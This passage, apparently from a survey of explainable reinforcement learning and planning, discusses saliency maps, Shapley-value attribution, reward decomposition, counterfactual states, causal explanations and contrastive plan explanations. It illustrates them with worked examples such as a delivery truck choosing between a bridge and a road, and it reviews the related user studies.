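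The trial mainly measures how good a hint each map is. SARFA marks the pieces that matter to the engine's move, which is normally the solution in a puzzle with a single correct move. A map can therefore be an excellent hint without matching the way Stockfish arrived at the move. In a second comparison, three experts rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with the majority of the experts better than the older maps did. This is good evidence that SARFA picks out what strong players consider relevant, but it does not show that the maps match the engine's calculation, which the experts could not see.

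### Maps as a source of hypotheses

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, one reply to Atrey and colleagues, accepts their criticism and adds the missing tests. It replaces the coloured picture with a short list of numbers. The researchers add up the saliency on each object, such as the ball, the paddle or the bricks, and average it over a fixed set of frames. They repeat this throughout training. Because the frames stay the same, any change in the numbers must come from the network's weights, which partly addresses the worry about edges and contrasts.

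In Breakout, they compared agents that had learned with four different algorithms. By the end of training, the two algorithms that estimate Q-values (DQN and QR-DQN) had about 60% of the saliency on the bricks, against about 20% for the two that train a policy directly (A2C and PPO). If these numbers mean anything, a change to the bricks should hurt the first pair more. The researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score,

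$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{perturbed}} - r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

where 0 means no effect and −1 means that the agent scores nothing. For DQN and QR-DQN, $\Delta r$ came close to −1 during training. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above it, which none of the agents attended to much, made no measurable difference to any of them.

They did something similar with a version of Pong that has a second ball. In one variant this ball earned no reward, but the trained agents' saliency maps still showed some saliency on it. The researchers then set up 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, but they sometimes played the unrewarded one. Swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences.

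The third check is weaker. A simulated arm had to press the button that matched a colour on a screen, and the maps suggested that it relied more on the sensed position of its joints than on vision. The researchers suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained new agents with buttons that moved. The maps for these agents showed more saliency on the buttons. This fits the suspicion, but the two groups were trained differently, and the new group performed far worse. Moving the buttons in front of the original agents would have been a more direct test.

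In Breakout, a map suggested a weakness and an experiment on the game confirmed it. This is the kind of evidence Atrey and colleagues had asked for. A trustworthy reading takes a lot of extra work, because somebody has to label the objects, train many agents and think of a change to the game that could prove the reading wrong.

### Attribution with Shapley values

The other reply is that the older methods' scores have no settled meaning. SARFA, for instance, gives a score of 0 to each of two matching notices about the bridge, although the agent needs at least one of them.

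Shapley values deal with such cases by considering every combination. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide credit among the members of a group. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, parties A and B hold 49 each and party C holds 2, and a bill needs a majority. Imagine the parties joining a coalition one after another. Whichever party joins second turns the coalition into a majority, and each party comes second in two of the six possible orders. All three therefore get a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only 2 seats. In general, if $F$ is the set of members and $v(C)$ is what a coalition $C$ achieves, the value of member $i$ is

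$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

The bracket on the right is what $i$ adds to $C$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$. Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The values must add up to the full group's result minus the result with nobody. Members who always add the same amount must get the same value, and a member who never adds anything must get 0. Finally, if two games are combined into a weighted sum, the values must combine in the same way.

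We can explain an agent by treating the features of a state as members of a group that share the credit. The two notices then get half the credit each, because whichever is added first accounts for the whole effect, and each comes first in half of the possible orders.

Several research groups had already applied SHAP, a standard software package for Shapley values, to agents' policies or value estimates. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that these groups had not worked out what the results meant for an agent that acts, and proposed their own framework, SVERL. Its fuller version, in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025), separates three things that a feature can contribute to: the agent's behaviour, meaning the probability that it takes a given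 action; the outcome, meaning the return it actually collects; and a prediction of that return, whether by the agent or by an observer.

### A car and two road signs

A small example from the 2025 paper shows how far these can differ. A car comes to a junction where a sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. The car turns right and reaches a second junction, where a sign points left and gives 2 miles. It turns left and arrives at the goal. Each move subtracts 1 from the return and arrival adds 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would also have led to the goal, by a route of the same length, but a wrong turn at the second takes the car off the map and ends the trip.

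The features are the direction and the distance on the sign. To find out what each contributes, one has to say what the car would do if it could not see one of them. Beechey and colleagues take the average of what it does in all the states that fit what it can still see, weighted by how often it visits them. The car spends half its decisions at each junction. If it sees neither feature, it turns right with probability 0.5. If it sees only "right", it must be at the first junction, so it turns right with probability 1. The same goes for "10 miles". The direction's contribution to the right turn is therefore the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

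$$\phi_{\text{direction}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = 0.25$$

The distance gets 0.25 as well. The explanation of outcomes assumes that the car has partial information at the junction in question and full information everywhere else. At the first junction, its return is 8 whichever way it turns, so both features get 0. At the second, either feature alone is enough for the car to turn correctly and get a return of 9. With neither, the car turns the wrong way half the time and gets −1, for an average of $(9 - 1)/2 = 4$. Each feature therefore gets $\tfrac{1}{2}[(9-4)+(9-9)] = 2.5$.

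For predictions, the car's behaviour stays the same and only the observer's estimate changes. An observer who sees nothing predicts 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Seeing either feature at the first junction lowers the prediction to 8.

| Contribution of each feature to | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (the turn taken) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome (return) | 0 | 2.5 |
| Prediction of the return | −0.25 | 0.25 |

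The first sign therefore affects what the car does but not its return, and a single map of "what mattered" at that junction would have to leave out one of these facts. The difference is starker in noughts and crosses. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is 0 in every state. When the opponent threatens to complete a line, the Shapley values for the prediction are 0 for all nine squares. For the outcome, the opponent's two marks get the highest values, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. The object scores of Iyer and colleagues and the value maps of Greydanus and colleagues seem to explain predictions, since both measure how an estimate changes when information is removed but never have the agent act without that information.

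The equal split between direction and distance may be misleading, though. If the car's program read only the arrow and ignored the distance, the calculation for behaviour would come out the same, because "10 miles" always goes with "right" on this route. Half the credit would then go to a number that the program never uses. An alternative is to fill in the missing feature independently of the other, which gives the direction 0.5 and the distance 0. But this means asking what the car would do at a sign that points right and gives 2 miles, and no such sign exists. Atrey and colleagues raised a similar objection to blurred frames. Beechey and colleagues prefer to stay with real states but leave the alternative open. An engineer who wants to know what the program reads would probably do better with the alternative.

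People can also invent plausible explanations for Shapley values. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that a taxi agent's y coordinate contributed much more to its return than its x coordinate. They gave the sensible explanation that a taxi that knew only its x coordinate might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place and incur a penalty. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the x and y terms. They added that their original discussion was not entirely incorrect but considered only some of the combinations of features. They also state that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or an agent's internal reasoning, and that any explanation built on them needs its own test. Atrey and colleagues agree on that point.

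### Estimating Shapley values in larger games

Considering every combination of features takes a lot of computation. A 4-by-4 Minesweeper board has 16 features, and so 65,536 combinations for each of its roughly 175,000 states, which Beechey and colleagues put near the limit of exact calculation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to estimate the Shapley values instead. One network learns how the agent would act with any given features hidden, and another uses its output to learn the values. Explaining outcomes requires a further network to estimate the return. Once trained, the networks give an explanation for any state in a single pass.

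Beechey and Şimşek tried this on Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code from clues. In a version with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. That means a typical miss of less than 0.1, which is small but not negligible next to the 0.25 in the road-sign example. They then tried versions with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, and the largest took about as many training steps as the one with 24 features. Nobody can compute the exact values for a game that size, so the second network's low error there shows only that it agrees with the first one, which is itself an approximation. In one state they examined, the credit went mainly to the second, third and fourth guesses, whose clues show that the code consists of one B and three Cs. The first guess got little or none, and Beechey and Şimşek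 call it redundant by that stage. But the later clues leave two possible places for the B, and a player needs the first guess's clue to choose between them. The low score may still be right for this agent, but the map's plausibility is not good evidence of that. Beechey and Şimşek ran no user study and call for one.

### A console whose workings are known

All of these disputes would be easier to settle if researchers could check attributions against a complicated system whose inner workings they knew completely. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) proposes using the Atari 2600 console itself as that system. The idea comes from neuroscience. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied that field's standard methods to a MOS 6502 microprocessor, whose design is fully known, and found that the methods produced meaningful-looking structure but missed how the chip works. The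 Atari 2600 runs on a cheaper version of the same chip.

Gradient methods don't work on an ordinary computer because it makes yes-or-no decisions and looks things up at whole-number addresses. A tiny change to the input usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues wrote two new versions of the console that run every step exactly as the original does but substitute smooth approximations when they calculate gradients. For example, the new versions treat each memory lookup as a weighted sum over all addresses, with a weight of 1 on the correct address and 0 on the rest, which gives the same output. A researcher can then trace which byte of the program affected a given pixel. On all 64 games they tested, both versions matched the reference emulator in every byte of memory and every pixel.

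Their demonstration uses Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number, so the plain gradient from joystick to screen is zero everywhere. Taken at face value, this would mean that the joystick has no effect. When Maier and colleagues added a smooth approximation of the position, the entire gradient for a push to the right fell on the cannon. In the reverse direction, the gradient for moving the cannon right was +35.7 for a push to the right, −35.7 for a push to the left and 0 for up and down, which matches the game's controls. The case is simple, but it shows that an attribution method can give an unambiguous wrong answer, and anyone can check the error.

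Maier and colleagues say that the console is not yet a benchmark. They do not rank attribution methods or study a learned agent, and no later paper seems to have scored methods on it by early December 2026. Even when one does, researchers will know how the game works but not why a neural network playing it makes its moves, unless they build the reason in, as Greydanus and colleagues did with their row of hint pixels.

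## Comparing the chosen action with an alternative

A saliency map is about the action the agent took, but a dispatcher who asks why the truck took the bridge usually has an alternative in mind, and the answer depends on which one. If the dispatcher expected the truck to take the road, a good answer is that the bridge is quicker on average. If they expected it to stay at the depot, the answer is the delivery reward, which the truck would also have earned by taking the road.

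*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) argues that when people ask why P happened, they always mean why P happened rather than Q, even when they leave Q unsaid. This is the main finding of Miller's survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller, a computer scientist, complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied instead on their own intuition about what makes a good explanation. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean "rather than leave it closed" or "rather than turn on the air conditioning". "Because she was hot" answers the first question but not the second, since being hot is also a reason to turn on the air conditioning.

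One reason to compare the chosen action with an alternative is that people mostly want explanations of things that surprised them. Someone who is surprised expected something else, and that expected alternative is the foil. Lipton adds that contrastive questions are easier to answer. To explain why a program labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", it is enough to point out that the animal has six legs. A full explanation of the label would also have to cover the eyes, wings and sting.

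Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller discusses, hold that some why-questions have no foil. In their view, people ask these plain questions out of curiosity, and answering them requires an unbroken causal story. They also distinguish three kinds of contrast. A dispatcher might ask why the truck took the bridge rather than the road, why it took the bridge when another truck took the road, or why it took the bridge today and the road yesterday. In the last two cases both events happened. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates Miller's formal definition, which covers these cases as well as the first. It defines a contrastive cause as a pair of values for the same variables, one for the fact and one for the foil. For the bridge and the road, the pair could be closure chances of 0.2 and 0.5.

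### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

The Q-values of 5.8 and 5.0 show that the agent ranks the bridge above the road, but not what the bridge has in its favour. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the different kinds of reward apart during training. The agent learns one Q-function $Q_c$ for each kind $c$, and still chooses the action with the highest total:

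$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

To compare two actions, they subtract the parts:

$$\Delta_c(s,a_1,a_2) = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

The truck has three kinds of reward:

| | Bridge | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Time | −3.2 | −5.0 | +1.8 |
| Damage | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Total | 5.8 | 5.0 | +0.8 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues display the differences as a bar chart. Three bars are easy to read, but the reward for the video game Dota 2, their example of a complicated one, has more than ten parts. They therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which begins by adding up everything that counts against the chosen action:

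$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

The explanation contains the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds $d$. Adding the advantages from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds $d$ gives this set. For the truck, $d$ is 1.0 and the time saved is worth 1.8, so the explanation needs to include only the time saved.

A second set shows why the explanation needs all of those advantages. It is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs the chosen advantages when the smallest of them is left out. Suppose the company also counts fuel, tolls and noise, and the bridge gains 0.5 on fuel but loses 1.0 on tolls and 0.1 on noise. The disadvantages now total 2.1. Time alone no longer outweighs them, but time and fuel together do, with a total of 2.3. Without fuel, only the 1.8 for time would remain, and damage and tolls outweigh that with a total of 2.0. The explanation is then that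 the bridge is better overall because of time and fuel, despite the damage and tolls. It leaves out noise.

This directly answers a contrastive question, using the same arithmetic that the agent uses to choose. But it groups the consequences by kind of reward, not by what might happen on the way. The 1.8 is an average over two outcomes, since the truck saves 3 hours when the bridge is open and loses 3 when it is closed. A dispatcher who reads that the bridge "wins on time" learns nothing about closures and may be annoyed the first day one happens.

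### Learning the parts correctly

The parts are only useful if they describe the same future. Suppose there are two ways to continue after the bridge: a gravel track that takes 1 hour and does damage worth 2, and a paved detour that takes 3 hours and does none. Both routes give a total reward of −3. An older method, HRA, trains each Q-function separately, as if its own kind of reward were the only one. The time part is then −1, based on taking the gravel track, and the damage part is 0, based on taking the detour. They add up to −1, which neither route can achieve.

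Juozapaitis and colleagues instead find the next action with the best total, $a^{+}$, and update every part on the assumption that the agent will take it:

$$a^{+} = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_{c} Q_c(s',a'), \qquad Q_c(s,a) \leftarrow Q_c(s,a) + \alpha \left( r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^{+}) - Q_c(s,a) \right)$$

They prove that each part converges to its correct value under the best policy if the agent stores its estimates in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. The proof does not cover neural networks, but their neural network version came close to the correct values in a small grid world.

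In the same grid world, an HRA agent stopped in the cell below a treasure and kept walking into the wall. The separate Q-values showed that it did this because stepping up to the treasure would end the game, while every other action left open a later trip to some gold. The agent's total counted both the treasure and the gold.

The second test was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it safely. The agent receives shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide it while it learns, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The bars showed that these rewards determined almost all the decisions of agents that landed well. Even near the ground, the penalty for crashing hardly affected the choice. The bars also revealed a training error in the HRA agent that a single total would probably have hidden. Some parts that could only be penalties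 had large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights. Early in training, it had produced small positive values, which later updates amplified.

These findings are for engineers, the audience Juozapaitis and colleagues intended; they were running a separate study with non-experts. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to actor-critic agents, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, and uses it to find out why training fails.

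### States in which the agent would choose differently

An explanation can also answer "why not the road?" by describing a situation in which the agent would have taken the road. If the chance of a closure is $p$, the bridge is worth $7 - 6p$ and the road is worth 5, so the two are equal when $p$ is one third. The dispatcher can learn that the truck took the bridge because the chance of a closure was 0.2, and that it would have taken the road if the chance had been above one third. This explanation includes the risk of closures, which the reward bars left out, and gives the dispatcher a rule they can apply on other days.

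A state like this is called a counterfactual state. Many states would change the truck's choice, but most explain very little. If the bridge were certain to be closed, the damage were ten times as high and the customer had moved to the other side of town, the agent might well choose the road, but the dispatcher couldn't tell which change mattered. A useful counterfactual state therefore differs from the real one in only a few small ways.

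The counterfactual state should also be reachable. The agent would switch if the road took less than 4.2 hours instead of 5, which is a single, modest change, but nobody can cut the travel time this morning. The closure forecast, by contrast, may rise within the hour. A state that can never occur is even worse, for the reason Atrey and colleagues gave against using half-blurred balls.

Saulières notes that methods of this kind are under-represented in reinforcement learning research, and most have run only on grid worlds and Atari games. A current implementation is EARL, a software library that includes two approaches. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) tested it on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*.

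GANterfactual-RL learns to produce counterfactual states from a large set of recorded states. It sorts these by the action the agent took and trains one network to turn a state from one group into a state from another. It trains a second network to distinguish the results from real states, which pushes the first to make them realistic. The method does not check whether the agent could get from the real state to the new one.

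RACCER searches for states by running the environment. States score higher if they are few actions away, if the agent would plausibly reach them under its own policy, and if those actions reliably lead to them despite chance. For the truck, waiting an hour at the depot is only one action, but if the forecast rises above one third on only one morning in ten, the resulting state scores low on reliability. EARL has three versions of RACCER. One builds a search tree, and the other two use an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the best candidates. Of these two, "Advance" searches forward from the present for a future in which the agent would act differently, and "Rewind" goes back a few steps and searches for a different past.

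In the bike-sharing test, the agent moved up to ten bikes at a time between five stations, using 38 features such as stocks, weather and shortages. Gajcin and colleagues picked the 100 states, out of 306, in which the choice of action mattered most, and every method found a counterfactual for 99% of them.

| Method | Time per explanation | Features changed | Plausible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | under 0.001 s | 69% | 82% |
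| RACCER, tree search | 191 s | 31% | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 s | 57% | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 s | 59% | 100% |

GANterfactual-RL needed more than half a day of training beforehand. Some of the states it generated were implausible because they broke simple rules, for example by putting more bikes at a station than it can hold. Every RACCER state was plausible because the simulator had produced it.

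The column on changed features is discouraging. Even the tree search changed about 12 of the 38 features, and GANterfactual-RL changed about 26. Some of this is hard to avoid, since stocks and shortages at several stations change together over time. But an explanation that lists twelve differences is much less simple than the one about the truck and its one third. Gajcin and colleagues also dropped the foil from the test and accepted any state in which the agent acted differently, which could mean moving six bikes instead of seven. They ran no user study and say that one should follow.

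### Causal models of the decision

The calculation for the truck was easy because the formula shows how the chance of a closure affects the choice. A structural causal model is a general way to write down such relationships. It consists of variables, with an equation for each one that depends on others, and a researcher can set a variable to a new value and work out what else changes. Some variables stay fixed as background. For example, a house fire needs oxygen, but people asking about the cause of a fire are rarely looking for that answer.

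In 2020, Madumal and colleagues used such a model to explain an action by following its effects to the agent's goal. For the truck, taking the bridge would mean fewer hours on the way, which would lead to an earlier delivery and a higher return. This explanation includes the later steps that a saliency map leaves out. The agent learns the equations during training, but somebody has to supply the diagram of what affects what. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, count this among the method's strong assumptions. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, need no diagram because they use a model that predicts future states. They sample many alternative worlds from the model and rank the causes by what happens in those worlds.

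Nashed and colleagues build their causal model from the calculation that produces the policy. They look for variables whose values caused the agent to take one action and not another. A variable counts as a cause if changing it can change the action, possibly after changing a set $W$ of other variables too, as long as changing the variables in $W$ alone would have made no difference. Its responsibility is

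$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of other variables that had to change. Raising the closure chance above one third is enough on its own to put the truck on the road, so the closure chance has a responsibility of 1. Each of the two matching notices about the bridge, which SARFA scored at 0, has a responsibility of 1/2, because the other notice has to go too before the action changes. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, averages a score of this kind over many possible changes. In larger problems it samples the changes, which means that it can miss a cause but never reports a false one.

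Applying the same procedure to different parts of the decision gives four types of explanation. For the truck, one could cite a feature of the present state (there is no closure notice), a reward (the penalty for damage is 1, and would have to exceed 1.8 to change the choice), a probability in the agent's model (the bridge is open on four days in five), or a future state (the truck may be at the customer's door in two hours). If the policy is a neural network with no explicit model, only the first type is practical.

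A robot in a grid world shows why the choice of type matters. At one junction it goes left, and the future that contributes most to the value of this move ends at a goal worth 80. But the most likely future, with a probability of 0.6, ends at a different goal worth −50. Someone who saw the robot arrive there would probably misjudge why it had gone left. In another version, the designers gave repairs a small positive reward. The list of causes became shorter because the robot now planned to keep getting repaired and would never visit two of the goals. Nashed and colleagues point out that the shorter list could alert a designer to a badly chosen reward.

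### Two studies of what people prefer

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies with about 200 people each. Participants watched clips of a simulated car on a motorway and read explanations of what it did, all in the form "The car did this because …".

In the first study, participants ranked seven explanations of each clip by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the new framework, one of each type, and three from older methods that cite state features, rewards or probabilities without a causal analysis. For each of these three types, participants preferred the causal version. Nashed and colleagues call the preference overwhelming, but participants also ranked the older state-feature explanations above the new framework's explanations by rewards and probabilities. So the kind of fact an explanation cited seems to have mattered at least as much as how the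 method found it. In an example from Nashed and colleagues, the older method explains a move to the right by saying that the car was in the left lane, while the causal version adds that a collision was two seconds away and the right lane was empty. Participants may have preferred the causal versions simply because they included useful facts like these.

In the second study, half the participants imagined being a passenger who could not intervene, and half imagined being a driver who could take over. They rated how each explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary. The two groups differed reliably only for explanations that cite future states. The most common answer was "somewhat agree", and the three ratings were positively correlated.

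Both studies measured what people thought of the explanations, but not whether people could then predict what the car would do. The trial in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), a later paper by Gyevnar and colleagues, didn't test prediction either. It found that the system's explanations raised people's trust in autonomous vehicles and scored as well as good explanations written by other participants. Miller suggests that if the aim is trust, a convincing explanation could sometimes be better than the most likely one. But the most likely explanation would be more useful to a dispatcher who has to decide when to overrule the truck.

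### Unstated alternatives and wrong values

All of these methods need a foil, and people often don't supply one. Nashed and colleagues list finding the foil as the first step of any explanation, but they assume that something else has already done it. Miller reports Lipton's argument that treating "why the bridge?" as "why the bridge rather than anything else?" amounts to asking for every cause. Miller suggests guessing the foil from what would normally have happened, or even from a person's gaze and gestures. The guess is easy for the truck, which has only two routes. It is harder for the bike-sharing agent, which chooses among hundreds of combinations of stations and numbers of bikes, and a new member of staff may have no expectation to guess. Miller later proposed that decision aids should let people explore the options themselves, which would avoid the guessing.

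The foil may also be a whole course of action. Suppose the dispatcher knows a farm track off the road that cuts the trip to 3 hours, for a return of 7.0. If the agent has never learned to use the track, its Q-value for the road is still 5.0, because a Q-value assumes that the agent follows its own policy after the first step. The reward bars would then explain why the bridge is better than the road without the track, when the dispatcher asked about the road with it. A planner with an explicit model can work out the dispatcher's whole plan.

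Reward decomposition also requires a reward whose parts mean something to the person asking. The truck's reward has such parts because the company wrote it that way. If a chess program gets 1 for a win and nothing otherwise, its chart would have only one bar. In Lunar Lander the parts had clear names, but the ones that decided most actions were there to help the agent learn, so an explanation based on them is accurate but not about landing safely.

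Finally, the agent's values may be wrong. For the agent that trained only in summer, the bars show that the bridge has a 3.0 advantage over the road on time. The bars are faithful to the agent's values, but they would mislead a dispatcher in winter, when closures remove much of that advantage. A search for a counterfactual state would do better here. The agent's choice would stay the same however high the search raised the forecast chance of a closure, and a dispatcher who saw that would know not to send this agent out in January.

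## Explanations drawn from a model of the task

A planner computes its plan from a planning model. Researchers in automated planning use the same model to compute explanations, and anyone who has the model can check an explanation against it. Most of their methods assume that the result of every action is certain. The truck's bridge may be open or closed, so the truck examples below use averages.

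### What each step makes possible

The STRIPS robot walked into the next room so that it could push the box back. Planning researchers call the connection between two such steps a causal link. A step has a causal link to a later step if it makes true a fact that the later step needs, and no step in between makes that fact false.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, which has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The robot may topple over if it moves with its arm out or its torso raised, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso, so the tucking step has two causal links to the move. The step looks like a waste of time to someone who doesn't know this, because it brings the block no closer to its destination.

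Causal links can also expose useless steps. Chakraborti and colleagues prove that in a lowest-cost plan, every step has a causal link to a later step or to the goal. Without such a link, the planner could delete the step and have a working plan that costs less. But a plan can have all these links and still be a poor one. Whether the truck takes the road or the bridge, loading puts the parcel in the truck, driving brings the truck to the customer, and unloading needs both. Because the links are the same on either route, they explain why the truck leaves the depot but not why it takes the bridge.

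### Forcing the alternative

A planner can explain why its plan is better than an alternative by working out the alternative. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) does this by turning the user's question into a restriction on the planning model $\Pi$. The restriction is a condition $\phi$ that the user expected the plan to meet, and adding it gives a new model $\Pi \times \phi$. Every plan for the new model is also a plan for $\Pi$ and satisfies $\phi$.

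If the dispatcher asks "why not the road?", $\phi$ is that the truck drives on the road. The program adds the fact "the truck has driven on the road" to both the model and the goal. Only driving on the road can make this fact true. The unchanged planner then solves the new problem. The forced plan has a return of 5.0, 0.8 less than the original plan's 5.8.

Reward decomposition gave the same difference, but a planner also replans every step after the forced one. If the planning model includes the farm track, which the learned agent never used, the forced plan can take it and return 7.0, showing that the dispatcher was right.

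A perfect planner would have found the track without help, but planners for large problems often have to settle for a plan that is good enough. Krarup and colleagues tested their method with randomly generated questions on standard planning problems. On the harder problems, many of the forced plans were better than the original, so a user's objection can improve the plan as well as explain it. In one case, the forced plan took about 171 units of time, down from 256.

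In their warehouse example, two robots, Tom and Jerry, store pallets on shelves that they must first set up. Tom sets up a shelf 8 minutes into a 20-minute plan, although Jerry doesn't bring the pallet until the end. A user who thinks Tom is rushing can ask why he doesn't do it at least 8 minutes later. In the plan with this delay, Tom is still at the shelf when Jerry needs to get there, so Jerry has to wait and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. Setting up the shelf early gets Tom out of the way. The program highlights the actions that differ between the two plans, but the user has to work out why they matter.

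The method fits the questions people ask, at least in a small study. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and the researchers classed 151 as contrastive questions about the plan. In the most common type, with 75 questions, participants asked why the plan included a certain action, and the researchers took the alternative to be leaving that action out. This reading is reasonable, but it means participants may have named an alternative themselves in far fewer than 151 questions.

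Answers usually came quickly in the tests with random questions, where the median extra planning time was below 4 seconds for every problem. But the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 restricted problems, which does not prove that no plan exists. Krarup and colleagues report the failure and leave the user to interpret it.

An early version of their paper also describes a trial with 20 volunteers, who questioned the warehouse plan for as long as they found it useful. Half saw the differences between the two plans in colour, with the costs highlighted, and the other half saw the same plans without these aids. The median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without it. The researchers report a highly significant difference, but their p-value is too small for a comparison of 20 people, so they seem to have counted each person's answers as independent.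 Since both groups received the forced plan, the trial tests the display more than the method. Several participants still wanted the program to explain the logic behind an action.

In a larger study, summarised in a seminar report by Baier and colleagues, more than 800 participants experienced simulated automated driving. Each notification gave the car's next step, a contrast with an alternative, or the value of its choice. Understanding and trust rose significantly among people over 60 who had experience with automated driving features and no prior distrust. The summary doesn't report results for the contrastive notifications separately, so it is little help in judging them.

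### Goals that conflict

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point out in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* that a single alternative plan can mislead, because it may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. If the truck takes the road and also delivers a second parcel late, the dispatcher can't tell whether the road made the delay unavoidable or the planner just happened to choose an order that caused it. Eifler and colleagues therefore look for what all the alternatives have in common.

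Some explanations address problems where the planner can't achieve every goal. In one example, three packages have to go to three places. One truck has 13 units of fuel and the other has none. The fuel is enough to deliver any two packages, but not all three. If the user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that every plan that delivers it leaves out at least one of the other two. With 16 units, there would be enough fuel to deliver all three.

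The three deliveries are a minimal unsolvable goal subset, which is a set of goals $G$ that no plan can achieve together, although each smaller set $G' \subsetneq G$ has a plan that achieves all of it. Once the planner has found all such sets, it can answer "why did you drop this goal?" for any dropped goal by listing the other goals in each set that contains it.

One way to find the sets is to start with all the goals and use the planner to check whether they are achievable together. If they aren't, the program removes one goal at a time and tests each smaller set, then repeats this for every set that is still impossible. An impossible set is minimal if removing any one of its goals makes it achievable. In the example, this takes four tests, one for all three packages and one for each pair. In the worst case, the number of tests doubles with every additional goal, so 19 goals could require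 more than 500,000 tests. A single question about one goal is easier to answer because the program can treat that goal as fixed and search only among the others. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues later developed faster algorithms in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*.

The goals can also be wishes about how the plan proceeds. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give a delivery problem with eleven wishes and ten minimal conflicts. One conflict is obvious, because the same package can't end up at both the post office and the packing station. Another is that a certain pair of packages can't travel in the same truck if the red truck avoids the road between the café and the packing station. A dispatcher could look at several good plans without noticing this second conflict.

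The same kind of search can explain why a suggested alternative is impossible. *RADAR-X* (2020) describes a planning interface in which the user proposes some actions. If no plan can include all of them, the program looks for the smallest groups of actions that conflict, or for the largest groups that still fit into a plan. The user then chooses which actions to give up.

Sometimes no plan exists, whatever the user gives up. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) looks for places or situations that every successful plan would have to pass through, such as the only doorway into a room. If the truck can reach the customer only through a gate that is too low for it, naming the gate is a better explanation than reporting that the planner found no plan.

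### Whether knowing the conflicts helps

*Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports the main test of goal conflicts, which measured both how well people did and what they thought of the explanations. Participants chose which wishes a plan should satisfy, looked at the resulting plan and tried again, for up to 30 minutes. Each wish was worth points, and a higher total earned a bigger bonus. Each of the three settings had 100 participants, half of whom could ask why the plan did not satisfy a wish.

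| Setting | Wishes | Minimal conflicts | Advantage with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent's afternoon errands | 13 | 25 | Significant throughout |
| Parcel deliveries | 15 | 37 | Significant from 15 minutes on |
| A Mars rover's tasks | 14 | 102 | Not significant |

The results for the first two settings are good evidence that the explanations can help people find better compromises, but they may overstate the benefit because the researchers excluded anyone in the explanation group who asked no questions. This probably removed some of the less motivated people from that group only.

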